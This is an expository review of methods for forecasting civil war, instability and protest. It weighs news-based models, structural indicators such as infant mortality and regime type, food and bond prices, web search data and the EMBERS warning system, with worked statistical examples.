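Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that their data on conflict come partly from news agencies. In the 2016 draft they argued that country fixed effects account for lasting differences in coverage. If reporters always miss half of the deaths in one country, comparing that country with itself removes much of the distortion. But fixed effects cannot account for changes in coverage over time, as in the election example. Topic shares help a little more, because extra articles do not automatically raise the share about conflict.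 They help less if editors send correspondents to cover tension, since those correspondents will write mostly about it.

Forecasting something that journalists do not count can show whether the models predict more than news coverage. Mueller and Rauh used the same newspaper topics to forecast large refugee movements, based on figures that local staff report directly to the UN refugee agency (UNHCR). They set thresholds of 30,000 and 130,000 refugees, which made these events about as common as armed conflict and civil war. The within forecast, which leaves out each country's fixed effect, did as well as the overall forecast or better. Newspaper topics therefore contain information about events themselves, and not only about future coverage.

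The refugee test answers only part of the objection. People often flee after fighting has begun, so a model could predict many refugee movements from wars already in the news. Crises that drive out 30,000 people are also the ones reporters are least likely to miss, so the test provides little information about small conflicts, which are the most vulnerable to reporting bias. UNHCR's refugee figures also omit people who flee within their own country.

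Weidmann's comparison of minor and deadly attacks suggests another way to check whether news models mainly predict coverage. If they do, they should do worse for severe violence, which gets reported almost everywhere. But Mueller and Rauh's news models predicted civil wars better than smaller armed conflicts in the 2018 study, and in the 2022 study they predicted months with at least 50 deaths at least as well as first deaths. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because large wars often grow out of smaller conflicts, which may make them easier to predict.

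Researchers can also estimate how many events went unreported by comparing two incomplete lists, a method that Cook and Weidmann recommend for selective reporting. In its simplest form, the estimate is

total events ≈ (events on list A × events on list B) / events on both lists

If one list has 50 attacks, the other has 40, and 20 are on both, the estimated total is 50 × 40/20, or 100 attacks. The two lists contain 70 different attacks, so about 30 are missing from both. The formula works only if attacks on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. News agencies' lists don't meet this condition, because agencies send reporters to the same cities and follow each other's stories. The lists therefore overlap too much, and the estimate is too low. If 30 attacks were on both lists instead of 20, the estimate would fall to 67, and only about 7 attacks would seem to be missing.

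Comparing news reports with records from armies or human rights groups would give a better estimate of how many attacks newspapers miss, because those organisations learn of attacks in other ways. But they mostly keep such records where a war is already under way, so there may be none for a remote district in a country believed to be at peace.

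## Which slow-moving conditions show where conflict is likely?

Structural indicators describe conditions that change over years or decades. Most statistical research on civil war relied on them before forecasters had large collections of news. They cover countries with no recent violence and little press attention. For example, survey teams can record whether a district has clinics and roads even if reporters never visit it.

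Researchers disagree about why these conditions matter. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler emphasized whether rebels can fund a rebellion, for example by looting natural resources. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin gave more weight to the weakness of poor states, and to the mountains and large populations that help rebels hide. Other scholars, including the sociologist Jack Goldstone, replied that most countries have people with grievances, and that nearly every government has far more military power than those people do. They argued that rebels succeed mainly where the people who run the state have turned against each other.

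### The Task Force model

The idea of divided elites shaped the best-known structural model, which the Political Instability Task Force developed with CIA funding. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published the model, which has four variables, in 2010 as *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. According to slides from Parus Analytics, the consulting firm of the political scientist Philip Schrodt, the Task Force collected 2,700 variables, but only a few were important predictors.

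Goldstone and colleagues listed the episodes of political instability that began between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. They counted civil wars (at least 1,000 deaths in total and 100 a year), genocides and mass killings of political opponents, and "adverse regime changes", which were mostly sharp falls in democracy or the collapse of central government. They treated events that overlapped or followed each other within five years as one episode. This gave 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years, a rate of just under 2%.

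Because there were so few onsets of instability, Goldstone and colleagues used a *case-control* design, which doctors use to study rare diseases. They compared each onset with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that had stayed stable. If an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with the 1967 data of three African countries that had no instability from 1965 to 1971. Because the controls came from the same region and year, the model's accuracy can't come from the fact that Africa had more wars than Europe, or that many wars began after the Cold War. Goldstone and colleagues had usable data for 117 onsets and 351 controls, and they repeated the analysis with two other random sets of controls.

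The table shows the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in countries with the condition. The rows on types of government compare each type with full autocracies, such as North Korea. The row on infant mortality compares a country at the 75th percentile worldwide with one at the 25th. An asterisk marks ratios that chance could explain.

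| Condition two years earlier | All instability | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 | 29 | 157 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 1.7* | 3.5* |
| High infant mortality | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | 22 | 17 | 1.1* |
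| State-led discrimination against a minority | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.6* |

The type of government most prone to instability is a partial democracy with factionalism. Voters choose the leader in competitive elections, but the rules are weak and rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Goldstone and colleagues give Thailand before its 2006 coup as an example. If a full autocracy had a 0.5% risk of instability, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism would have a risk of about 16%. This estimate is imprecise, since the odds ratio of 37 could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 101.

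The ratio of 157 for regime change partly reflects how regime change is defined. A country can qualify by falling at least six points on a 21-point scale of democracy, but a full autocracy is already too near the bottom to fall that far, so it can qualify only in other ways, such as collapse or revolution. The ratio for civil war isn't affected by this definition and is still 29.

The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that the experts who code factionalism take some low-level violence into account, such as voter intimidation, so the model may partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of protest and political violence. The odds ratios for the types of government hardly changed, which is good evidence that the factionalism measure captures more than unrest.

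A war in a neighbouring country can spread because refugees, weapons and fighters cross borders. Discrimination gives a group a grievance and a shared identity to organise around, which may be why it is associated with civil war but not with coups.

Infant mortality rarely causes conflict itself, but it helps show where conflict is likely because a child's survival depends on many other conditions, including clean water, food, the mother's schooling, a road to the clinic and a government that pays its nurses. In an oil state where the money reaches only a few families, infant mortality tends to stay high even if average income is high. It is therefore a single measure that reflects poverty, inequality and weak government, and estimates exist for nearly every country. It is a poor guide to policy, however, because a vaccination campaign could save thousands of children without changing those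 underlying conditions or making war less likely.

Goldstone and colleagues measured infant mortality relative to the world average for the year. Suppose a country cuts infant mortality from 100 deaths per 1,000 births to 80, while the world average falls from 60 to 40. Its rate has risen from about 1.7 times the world average to twice the average, so its predicted risk rises even though more of its infants survive.

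### How accurate was it?

The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases two years ahead. Neural networks did not do substantially better. About 59% of the model's warnings were correct in the matched sample, where one case in four was an onset. That share would be lower in the real world, where fewer than one country-year in fifty has an onset.

Goldstone and colleagues ranked the world's countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using weights estimated only from earlier data and leaving out countries that already had an episode of instability under way. Of the 21 onsets in those years, 18 came in countries in the top fifth of the ranking, and none came in the bottom two-fifths. The top fifth also included 233 country-years that stayed stable, so about 7% of its country-years had an onset. Onsets were still about 24 times as likely there as in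 the other ranked countries.

This test was not fully blind, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's accuracy varied a great deal over time, peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rates as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. The original choice of variables may also have suited the test decade by luck.

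The model was also much better at predicting where instability would occur than when. With data from four years before an onset instead of two, it still classified 75% of cases correctly, which suggests that it did not depend on signs of an approaching crisis. Almost half of the countries that entered the top tenth of risk had an onset within five years, and nearly 70% had one within ten. A high ranking therefore indicates risk over the next decade more than in any particular year. This fits the low within score that Mueller and Rauh found for a model with similar variables.

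### Significant causes that predict poorly

The Task Force model leaves out many well-known causes of war. Ethnic diversity, inequality, inflation and dependence on oil exports were all statistically insignificant once the model included its four variables. Some had been significant in earlier studies, but researchers had rarely tested whether they could predict conflict. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argued that the field had paid too much attention to statistical significance and too little to prediction, and so gave little accurate guidance on where conflict would start next.

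A cause of war can be highly statistically significant and still nearly useless for forecasting. Suppose, as an invented example, that civil wars begin in 3% of country-years among oil exporters and 1.5% among other countries. There would then be 60 onsets in 2,000 country-years for exporters and 120 in 8,000 for the rest. If the cases were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Yet if a forecaster warned of war in every oil exporter every year, 97% of the warnings would be wrong, and two-thirds of the wars would begin in other countries without a warning. A significance test shows only that a difference probably isn't zero, and with enough data even a small difference is significant.

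*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used Fearon and Laitin's model of civil war, one of the most cited in political science, to forecast civil wars from 2000 to 2009, when 33 began. With a warning threshold of 50%, the model predicted two of them, both in Nigeria, and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, it predicted 15 and raised about 250 false alarms. Its AUC was 0.65.

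Part of this poor result comes from the way Ward and colleagues made the forecasts. They accumulated each country's risk from year to year until a war began, so the forecast risk rose every year a country stayed at peace. In the record of past conflicts, risk falls as peace lasts. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that Fearon and Laitin set out to explain civil wars, not forecast them. But Goldstone and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. When they tested Fearon and Laitin's variables on their own matched cases, the variables classified about 71% of onsets correctly, ten percentage points fewer than the Task Force model. Mountains, oil and ethnic divisions made no significant contribution.

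*Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the blog Predictive Heuristics, argues that a variable that never changes can't help to predict when a war will start. Bolivia is far more mountainous than Paraguay, which may help to explain why the two countries differ, but neither country's terrain will change by next year.

### Pressures that build up over decades

Some structural conditions do change, and the complexity scientist Peter Turchin has used them to forecast a period of unrest. His structural-demographic theory builds on Goldstone's work on revolutions in early modern Europe and Asia. According to the theory, when workers are plentiful, wages grow more slowly than the economy and the owners of land and businesses get richer. More people then have the wealth or education to expect a position of power, but the number of such positions hardly grows. Turchin calls this elite overproduction.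 Some of the people who miss out turn against the system and lead workers whose wages have stagnated. A state that is deep in debt and has lost the public's trust struggles to buy off or suppress the opposition.

Turchin combines these pressures by multiplying them:

political stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state

If each of the three rises by half, political stress becomes about 3.4 times as high. If one of them is close to zero, stress stays low however bad the other two are, so the theory implies that poverty alone does not produce revolutions.

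In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade. He expected the American peak around 2020, partly because earlier waves of political violence there had come about 50 years apart, around 1870, 1920 and 1970. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compares the prediction with counts of unrest in the United States, Britain and several other West European countries. Anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in all of them.

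This forecast is weak evidence for the theory, though Turchin deserves some credit for making it publicly, ten years ahead, when few people expected unrest in rich democracies. His letter set no threshold for how much unrest would count as a success, and he helped judge the outcome himself. Protest rose in much of the world in the 2010s, so the rise in these countries may have had little to do with their particular wages and elites. The archive behind the counts also takes its unrest data largely from the New York Times, so the counts may partly reflect what the newspaper's editors found interesting.

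Many historians doubt that societies follow general laws of this kind. Three earlier peaks are too few to establish a 50-year cycle, and the theory did not include the pandemic or the police killing of George Floyd, which both contributed to the unrest of 2020. Turchin could answer that some event will set off unrest in a society under stress. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost every decade has an event that could do so. A better test would be whether, across many countries, unrest rose most where measured stress had risen most.

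### Does the course of a dispute matter more than its setting?

Even Turchin's indicators change too slowly to identify a dangerous month. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, proposed forecasting from the steps by which a dispute escalates. They used theories of escalation to select the ICEWS event types that should matter, whereas most forecasters had merged the types into a few broad classes. They reported an AUC of 0.82 for civil war onsets one month ahead and 0.85 for six months, with up to 0.92 in some versions. Their model beat models that used event data without such a theory and models based on structural indicators. They concluded that "process can substitute for structure" over short periods.

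Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, repeated Blair and Sambanis's analysis and came to the opposite conclusion, finding that several of the models without a theory did better than the escalation model. They also reported that Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the structural models incorrectly and had scored their forecasts for the first half of 2016 on incidence instead of onset.

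The numbers depended mostly on how each team drew the curve whose area is the AUC. Suppose a test has only three onsets, and the model ranks them above 100%, 95% and 45% of the peaceful cases. The AUC is the average of the three, 0.80. The curve plotted from these data has three large steps. Blair and Sambanis had replaced such steps with a smooth curve, whose area depends partly on the shape the researcher assumes. Beger and colleagues used the unsmoothed curve, which is standard in the field.

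In their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) called the smoothing a minor technical choice and the other criticisms misguided or inconsequential. They reported that their model matched or outperformed the alternatives on a range of other measures.

The unsmoothed curve is the better choice, because its area is exactly the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. But if smoothing can change which model ranks first, the test probably has too few onsets to show which is better. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Beger and colleagues accept that theory can matter in forecasting, and Blair and Sambanis want researchers to test its value instead of assuming it.

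### What past violence already contains

Structural indicators face a more serious rival than event data, which is the record of past violence. Mittermaier and Gottwick's study of West Africa shows the problem clearly. They divided the region into grid cells and forecast whether each would have communal violence in each three-month season of 2020. They trained their random forests on 2012 to 2019. Every model had population density and night-time lights, a rough measure of local wealth. They then added different groups of data:

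- environment: rainfall, temperature, soil moisture, vegetation, farming and food insecurity
- governance: type of government, ethnic groups, distance from government centres, and surveys of trust in traditional leaders and local authorities
- past violence in the cell and around it.

Environmental variables improved predictions more than governance variables in models without past violence, but neither made any real difference in models that included it. Random forests give slightly different results on each run, and this variation was often larger than the differences between the models.

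Mittermaier and Gottwick's explanation is that past violence already reflects the effects of drought and bad government, so they do not conclude that these conditions are harmless. If poor land rights cause clashes in a district, the district has probably had clashes before, and a model that includes those clashes does not need data on land rights. In Colombia and Indonesia, Blattman and his co-authors found that rich social and economic data could largely replace detailed histories of violence, which also suggests that the two contain much of the same information.

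Mittermaier and Gottwick used *SHAP values*, which divide a forecast among its inputs, to find out what the environment and governance data contributed. Suppose a model puts a district's risk at 3% with no information about the district, 9% given only that there is a drought, 20% given only its past violence, and 21% given both. Drought adds six points if it is included first and one point if it is included after past violence. Its SHAP value is the average, 3.5 points. Past violence adds 17 points if included first and 12 if included second, so its SHAP value is 14.5. The two values add up to the full rise from 3% to 21%.

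Drought thus gets credit for 3.5 points, although removing it would change the forecast by only one. In this way, a group of indicators can clearly influence a model without making it more accurate. In the full model, governance indicators had more influence than environmental ones, with trust in local government and traditional leaders near the top. In the models without past violence, environmental indicators had helped more than governance. A high SHAP value shows that an indicator influenced the model's forecasts, but it does not prove that the indicator causes conflict. The reversal between models is also a reason to put little weight on either ranking.

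### Long peace and long horizons

Past violence can replace structural indicators only where there has been enough of it. Communal violence is frequent in the worst districts, so a few years of records are enough to identify them. Suppose a dangerous district has a 10% chance of violence each season and a safe one has a 2% chance. Over eight years, or 32 seasons, only about 3% of the dangerous districts would have no violence, compared with 52% of the safe ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a district with no violence in that period has only a 6% chance of being dangerous.

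Civil wars are much rarer. Suppose a fragile country has a 1% chance of civil war each year and a stable one has a 0.2% chance. Then 74% of fragile countries and 94% of stable ones would go 30 years without a civil war. If we initially put the chance that a country is fragile at 50%, 30 years without a civil war would lower our estimate only to 44%. Infant mortality and the type of government could help us distinguish fragile countries from stable ones when we can't do so from their records of violence.

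In Mueller and Rauh's tests on countries with ten years of peace, slow-moving data predicted conflict one month ahead clearly better than the history of violence did. Mittermaier and Gottwick expect that broader models may pick up warning signs where violence is new. However, new outbreaks in Colombia and Indonesia remained hard to predict even with hundreds of risk factors. Slow-moving data can produce a reasonable list of peaceful places at risk, but the list will be long and most places on it will stay peaceful.

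Slow-moving conditions should also matter more in forecasts many years ahead. Last month's deaths are much less useful for predicting conflict ten years away, and nobody can project the news of 2035, but demographers publish projections of population and education decades ahead. Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) used such projections, along with poverty, ethnic composition and past conflicts, to forecast the risk of conflict in every country from 2010 to 2050. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the forecasts with what had happened by 2018. With a risk threshold of 50%, the model had predicted 30% of the wars, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised the share of wars predicted to nearly 70% and the false positive rate to 3.5%.

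These are good results for forecasts made years in advance, although they include wars that were already going on when the forecasts began. The model correctly forecast a conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the one in Sri Lanka, but missed those in Libya and Syria. Nygård and colleagues describe it as good at predicting which countries will have a war but poor at predicting when. It put the risk for the United States at around 10% in every year from 2010, which is high for a rich country but does not show the build-up that Turchin expected. Bowlsby and colleagues are less optimistic about this model and found problems in it similar to those of the Task Force model.

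### How the data age

Most structural indicators come out once a year, often a year or more late. A two-year forecast based on 2025 figures may not be ready until late 2026, which leaves about a year of warning. This delay does little harm if the indicator hardly changes, but it matters when a government collapses or a democracy turns into a dictatorship within months.

Data are also scarcest for the countries that forecasters most need to assess. Goldstone and colleagues had to drop 24 of their 141 episodes of instability, mostly because newly independent countries such as Bosnia, Croatia and Georgia had no reliable figures from two years earlier. Some series have ended, including two that the 2010 model relies on. Polity, the source of the Task Force's types of government, runs only to 2018 in its fifth version, and the discrimination scores from the Minorities at Risk project stop in 2006.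 A forecaster using the model today would have to find replacements for these two of its four variables.

UN agencies publish an infant mortality estimate for almost every country and year, but many poor countries do not register all births and deaths, so their estimates depend heavily on household surveys. The most important are the Demographic and Health Surveys, which began in 1984 with American funding and have covered about 90 countries. Interviewers ask women about all the children they have had and which of them died. A country typically has a survey about every five years, and the standard infant mortality figure is an average over the five years before the interviews.

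The US government ended its funding for the surveys in February 2025, while dismantling its aid agency, USAID. Work stopped on surveys already under way. The Gates Foundation later provided temporary money to finish some of them, but this does not replace a permanent programme.

Forecasters may not notice the loss at first. UN statisticians fit a smooth curve through the surveys they have and extend it to the present, so a country without a new survey still gets a figure every year. If its clinics close and more children die, the estimated death rate may keep falling, and a structural model would then show a declining risk of conflict.

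## Which fast-moving indicators help with timing, and do they improve on news?

Food prices, exchange rates, bond prices and internet searches can change within days. That makes them better suited to predicting when conflict or instability will start than infant mortality or the type of government, which change little from month to month. These faster indicators also don't depend directly on what journalists write, so they might fill some gaps in news coverage.

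Like slow-moving conditions, fast-moving indicators can have a real connection with unrest and still not improve forecasts. They may rise only after the violence has started, or repeat information the model already gets from the news. To show that an indicator improves on news, researchers have to add it to a model that already includes news and check whether the forecasts get better. Mueller and Rauh did this for commodity prices and found no visible gain. Most research on other fast-moving indicators uses weaker tests.

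### Food prices

Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, compared the dates of food riots with the Food Price Index, a monthly measure of world prices from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 2008, when the index peaked, more than 60 food riots broke out in 30 countries. The index then fell, but it rose above its 2008 peak around the end of 2010, as the Arab uprisings began. They concluded that riots become likely when the index is above 210, and calculated that the probability of so many riots occurring above that level by chance was less than one in ten million.

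Their explanation is that people put up with a bad government as long as it keeps them safe and fed. When poor families can no longer afford food, they have little left to lose, and almost any incident can start a mass protest. The protesters then raise their other complaints too, which hides the role of food. On 13 December 2010, Lagi and Bar-Yam warned the US government of unrest due to food prices. Four days later a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and the uprisings followed.

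The early warning deserves some credit, but the threshold is much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Lagi and colleagues chose 210 after looking at when the riots happened, so it naturally separates riots from quiet months well. They also explained away the exceptions, attributing three riots at lower prices to local conditions, such as floods in India, and treating two others as early signs of the coming peak. They counted the Arab uprisings across all countries as a single event and put the probability of a chance match with high prices at just under 6%. With one event, that figure is just the share of months with prices that high.

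Lagi and colleagues also forecast unrest by fitting a curve to the gradual rise in food prices beneath the peaks and extending it. The curve crossed the threshold in July 2012, or in 2013 after correcting for inflation, and they expected persistent and growing unrest around the world from then on. Food prices instead stayed near the threshold for a while, then fell steeply in 2014 and 2015. When mass protests broke out in Chile, Lebanon and Iraq in 2019, the food price index was well below the 2011 threshold.

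The index has the same value for every country, so even a perfect threshold might identify a dangerous year but couldn't show which countries were most at risk. In March 2011, for example, the index was as high for Switzerland as for Syria. Infant mortality has the opposite problem. To compare countries, a forecaster would also need to know how much food each one imports and what people there pay for food. Lagi and colleagues point out that some governments held food prices down in 2011 because they remembered the riots of 2008.

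The timing of riots and price peaks also can't show which caused the other. Unrest can push up food prices by closing roads and markets, and a drought can cause both. Bellemare (2015), in *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest*, used natural disasters to get around this problem. The method first estimates how much disasters change food prices, then relates unrest only to that part of the price changes. Unrest cannot cause an earthquake or a flood, so any remaining link should run from prices to unrest. Bellemare found that higher food prices led to more unrest between 1990 and 2011, but more volatile prices did not.

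This method assumes that disasters affect unrest only through food prices, which may not hold. For example, a government that mishandles earthquake relief may face protests even if bread stays cheap. Still, Bellemare's study is better evidence that food prices cause unrest than the fact that both peaked at the same time.

The study doesn't show that food prices improve forecasts. To isolate the effect of prices, it uses only the price changes that disasters explain. A forecaster would want to use all price changes, whatever their cause, and would need to know how many outbreaks they predict and how many false alarms they produce. Mueller and Rauh's result for commodity prices doesn't settle this, because they weight prices by each country's exports. Those prices reflect a copper exporter's loss of income much better than the cost of bread in a country that imports its wheat.

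### Government bonds

Investors who lend to a government have reason to worry about war, because a government at war may stop paying its debts. If they think default has become more likely, they pay less for its bonds, which raises the yield, the annual return to someone who buys a bond at the current price. Bond prices change daily, and people with money at stake might notice danger that others ignore.

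In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought war was before conflicts within and between states that began between 1816 and 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk beforehand and react with surprise once fighting started, and their record did not improve over the two centuries. Chadefaux suggests that governments may act to avoid a war that is widely expected, so the wars that do break out tend to be ones that few people saw coming.

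Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, dispute his reading of the evidence. A fall in bond prices after a war begins does not prove that investors had misjudged the risk. Take an invented bond that will pay 100 in a year, or only 60 if there is a war, and ignore interest. Investors who correctly put the chance of war at 10% will pay

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96

The price drops by 36 if war breaks out and rises by 4 if it doesn't. An investor with many such bonds breaks even, because a gain of 4 in nine cases out of ten balances a loss of 36 in the tenth. But a researcher who looks only at the countries that went to war will see the price drop by 36 every time.

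Nobody can read the chance of war directly from a bond price. In this example, a price of 96 would fit a 10% chance of losing 40, but also a 5% chance of losing 80. Real bond prices also reflect the chance that the government defaults for reasons unrelated to war.

Rexer and colleagues studied daily bond prices around 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020. They counted an outbreak when two armed actors first clashed or when serious violence between them resumed after an unusually long lull, so some countries already had other fighting when an outbreak began. They compared each affected country's bonds, from 30 days before an outbreak to 30 days after, with the bonds of countries that had no outbreaks during the entire study period.

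Before the outbreaks, the two groups of bonds moved in parallel, so bond prices gave no general warning in the last month of peace. Two weeks after the start of a conflict involving the state, bond prices in the affected countries had fallen by 1.2 points, where 100 points is face value. Rexer and colleagues estimate that investors initially priced in 14% of the damage they should have expected, and about 75% after 15 days.

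Bond prices fell most where there had been no conflict in the previous ten years, so these onsets seem to have surprised investors most. They are also the hardest for forecasters to predict. Fighting in the capital had almost four times the effect of fighting elsewhere. Attacks on civilians and clashes between non-state groups had no measurable effect on average, presumably because they seldom stop a government from paying its debts. Bond prices would therefore be a poor guide to communal violence even if they did move in advance.

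Investors also appear to get much of their information from the news. Bond prices fell more when a conflict received heavy coverage after it began, and less when it had already received heavy coverage in the weeks before. The second finding suggests that investors had already reassessed the risk from the earlier articles. To that extent, a forecaster who has the articles gains little by adding bond prices. Many of the most fragile states have no bonds on international markets in any case.

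Bonds may be more useful for wars between states. In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) built an index from more than 300,000 monthly bond prices from more than 90 countries since 1822. They found that military threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened state but not those of the state making the threat. Investors therefore react to some dangers before any fighting. But newspapers also report public threats, and a forecaster needs to know which ones will lead to war. Bond prices would not help with that if they fell after every threat, including the empty ones.

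### Panels with hundreds of indicators

Another approach is to train a model on almost every available statistic instead of selecting a few in advance. The IMF working paper *Forecasting Social Unrest* (Redl and Hlatshwayo, 2021) used more than 340 economic, social and political indicators for 125 countries between 1996 and 2020. About two-thirds of the time, its model correctly predicted whether a country would have unrest in the following year. The most influential indicators included earlier unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones.

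Food price inflation is the only one of those three that responds quickly to economic conditions. Its influence fits Bellemare's findings, and it has an advantage over a world index because it differs between countries. But Redl and Hlatshwayo measured influence with SHAP values, which can be high even for an indicator the model doesn't need, so their results don't show how much worse the model would have done without food prices. The forecasts also cover a whole year, so they can't identify a dangerous month.

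Indicators that don't come from news text could also provide a better check on whether unrest occurred. Zebrowski and Afli (2024), in *Predicting Country Instability Using Bayesian Deep Learning and Random Forest*, used event records from GDELT to forecast unrest in countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Sudan. They report 85% accuracy for current data and 75% when looking ahead. But they also used GDELT to decide when unrest had occurred, by looking for clusters of recorded protests, so the model could score well by predicting day-to-day changes in GDELT's own counts. The accuracy figures also mean little unless we know how common unrest was. Zebrowski and Afli recommend checks against other data.

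### Searches and page views

People often look up a country when they hear of trouble there, and its residents may search for information about a protest or a new law. Google Trends shows how the popularity of a search term changes, and Wikipedia publishes view and edit counts for each page. Both sources are free and up to date.

Oswald (2025), in *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, calls search and page-view measures "salience variables" and argues that searches can rise before violence gets worse because people react to protests, violent behaviour or public announcements. According to Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent* (2026), he found that Google Trends and Wikipedia page views can help predict the intensity of conflict in both countries and provinces.

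Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Proposing a new data source for conflict forecasting* (2022) describes a study in which Oswald and Daniel Ohrenhofer treated views of a country's Wikipedia page as a sign of international interest, and edits as a sign of political disagreement. Views improved their forecasts of changes in battle deaths, but edits did not. The Loop's *Using Wikipedia for conflict forecasting*, an article about the same research, reports that views were most useful for early signs of tension and for long-term trends, such as those in Egypt, Nigeria and Cameroon. They were less useful for sudden, sharp changes, as in Niger, Libya and Mali, which is a serious limitation because the indicator's main attraction is speed.

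Edits may still be useful for forecasting protests. Oswald (2026), in *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*, describes editing activity as a measure of controversy that can peak before or during protests. He found that changes to certain pages help predict mass mobilisation in autocracies, where the press is often least free. It makes sense that a measure of political disagreement would predict protests better than it predicts deaths in an existing war.

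The main doubt is whether searches add any information to the news. Journalists also cover the events that Oswald mentions as reasons for searches, and many people open a Wikipedia page because they have just read an article. Views of a country's page also reflect international interest, so a remote rebellion that foreign editors ignore will probably attract few views. Searches could add most where the government controls the newspapers but people can still use the internet freely. The improvement that Oswald and Ohrenhofer found does not show whether page views would help a model that already had news topics.

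Google Trends can also mislead anyone who tests it on past conflicts. It reports searches relative to the busiest point in the chosen period, which it sets to 100. Suppose searches about a country increase fivefold in the month before a war, then rise to ten times that level when the war starts. Before the war, a forecaster would see the series rise from 20 to 100. Someone who downloaded the same series a year later would see it rise from 2 to 10 over that month, because the wartime peak now sets the scale. The later figures depend on what happened after the forecast date, so a fair test has to use the figures as they stood at the time.

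### EMBERS, a system that mixed sources

EMBERS combined news, social media and economic data, and recorded its forecasts before the events. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (*'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, 2014) built it for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From November 2012 it issued about 40 warnings a day of strikes, protests and other civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. Each warning gave a date, a place (down to the city where possible), the group involved, the reason for the protest and a probability. These events are far more frequent than wars, so the team could check the results every month.

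Five separate models produced the warnings:

- The *planned protest model* searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike". In ordinary text, it also required a future date in the same sentence. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- The *volume model* was a regression that used LASSO to choose its inputs. These included daily counts of protest-related words in tweets, news and blogs, events from ICEWS and GDELT, exchange rates, and use of Tor, a network that hides people's identity online. A later version also used food prices.
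- The *query expansion model* started with a few words such as "protest" and "march". It found tweets containing them, added other words that were typical of those tweets, and searched again until the list settled down. This allowed it to pick up new causes of protest, such as a toilet paper shortage in Venezuela.
- The *cascades model* measured how topics spread from Twitter users to their followers, and used this to forecast protests on the following day.
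- The *baseline model* ignored current signals. If the same combination of place, type of protest, group and day of the week had occurred at least twice in three months, it forecast another such protest two weeks ahead.

Another program combined the five sets of warnings. It discarded a warning if an earlier one had the same date, place, reason and group. If only the dates differed, and by no more than two days, it treated the new warning as an update. When a model did not name a city or group, the program filled in a likely one based on past events. It could also replace an improbable city with a more probable one nearby. It then estimated the quality of each warning and held back the weakest. Users who wanted fewer but better warnings could raise the minimum quality.

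Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, scored the results independently against their Gold Standard Report, the list of protests that Wang and colleagues later used to check GDELT and ICEWS. An algorithm then paired warnings with protests and gave each pair a score out of 4:

quality = date + location + type + group

Each part is worth up to 1 point. The date score drops by one-seventh of a point for each day of error, reaching zero after a week. A warning earns a third of a point each for the right country, state and city, and type is scored in a similar way. Suppose EMBERS forecasts a peaceful protest by teachers over wages in one city, but teachers hold a violent protest over wages two days later than forecast, in another city in the same state. The warning gets 5/7 for the date, 2/3 for the location, 2/3 for the type and 1 for the group, a total of about 3.05.

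In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report in detail, matched warnings had an average quality of 3.11, about the same as this one. EMBERS predicted 82% of the protests, 69% of its warnings matched a protest, and warnings came an average of almost nine days before the newspaper report.

Under the basic rules, a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the forecast date, as long as no other warning had already been matched to it. This is a very easy test in countries with frequent protests. In seven of the ten countries, either every protest matched a warning or every warning matched a protest. For example, every protest in Brazil matched a warning but 55% of the warnings matched nothing, while in Paraguay all the warnings matched but 35% of the protests had no warning. Precision and recall in these countries mostly show whether EMBERS issued more or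 fewer warnings than there were protests, so the quality score is more informative.

The lead time is also somewhat overstated, because it is measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest rather than the day it took place. If people protested on Monday and the newspaper reported it on Wednesday, a warning on Tuesday counted as one day early.

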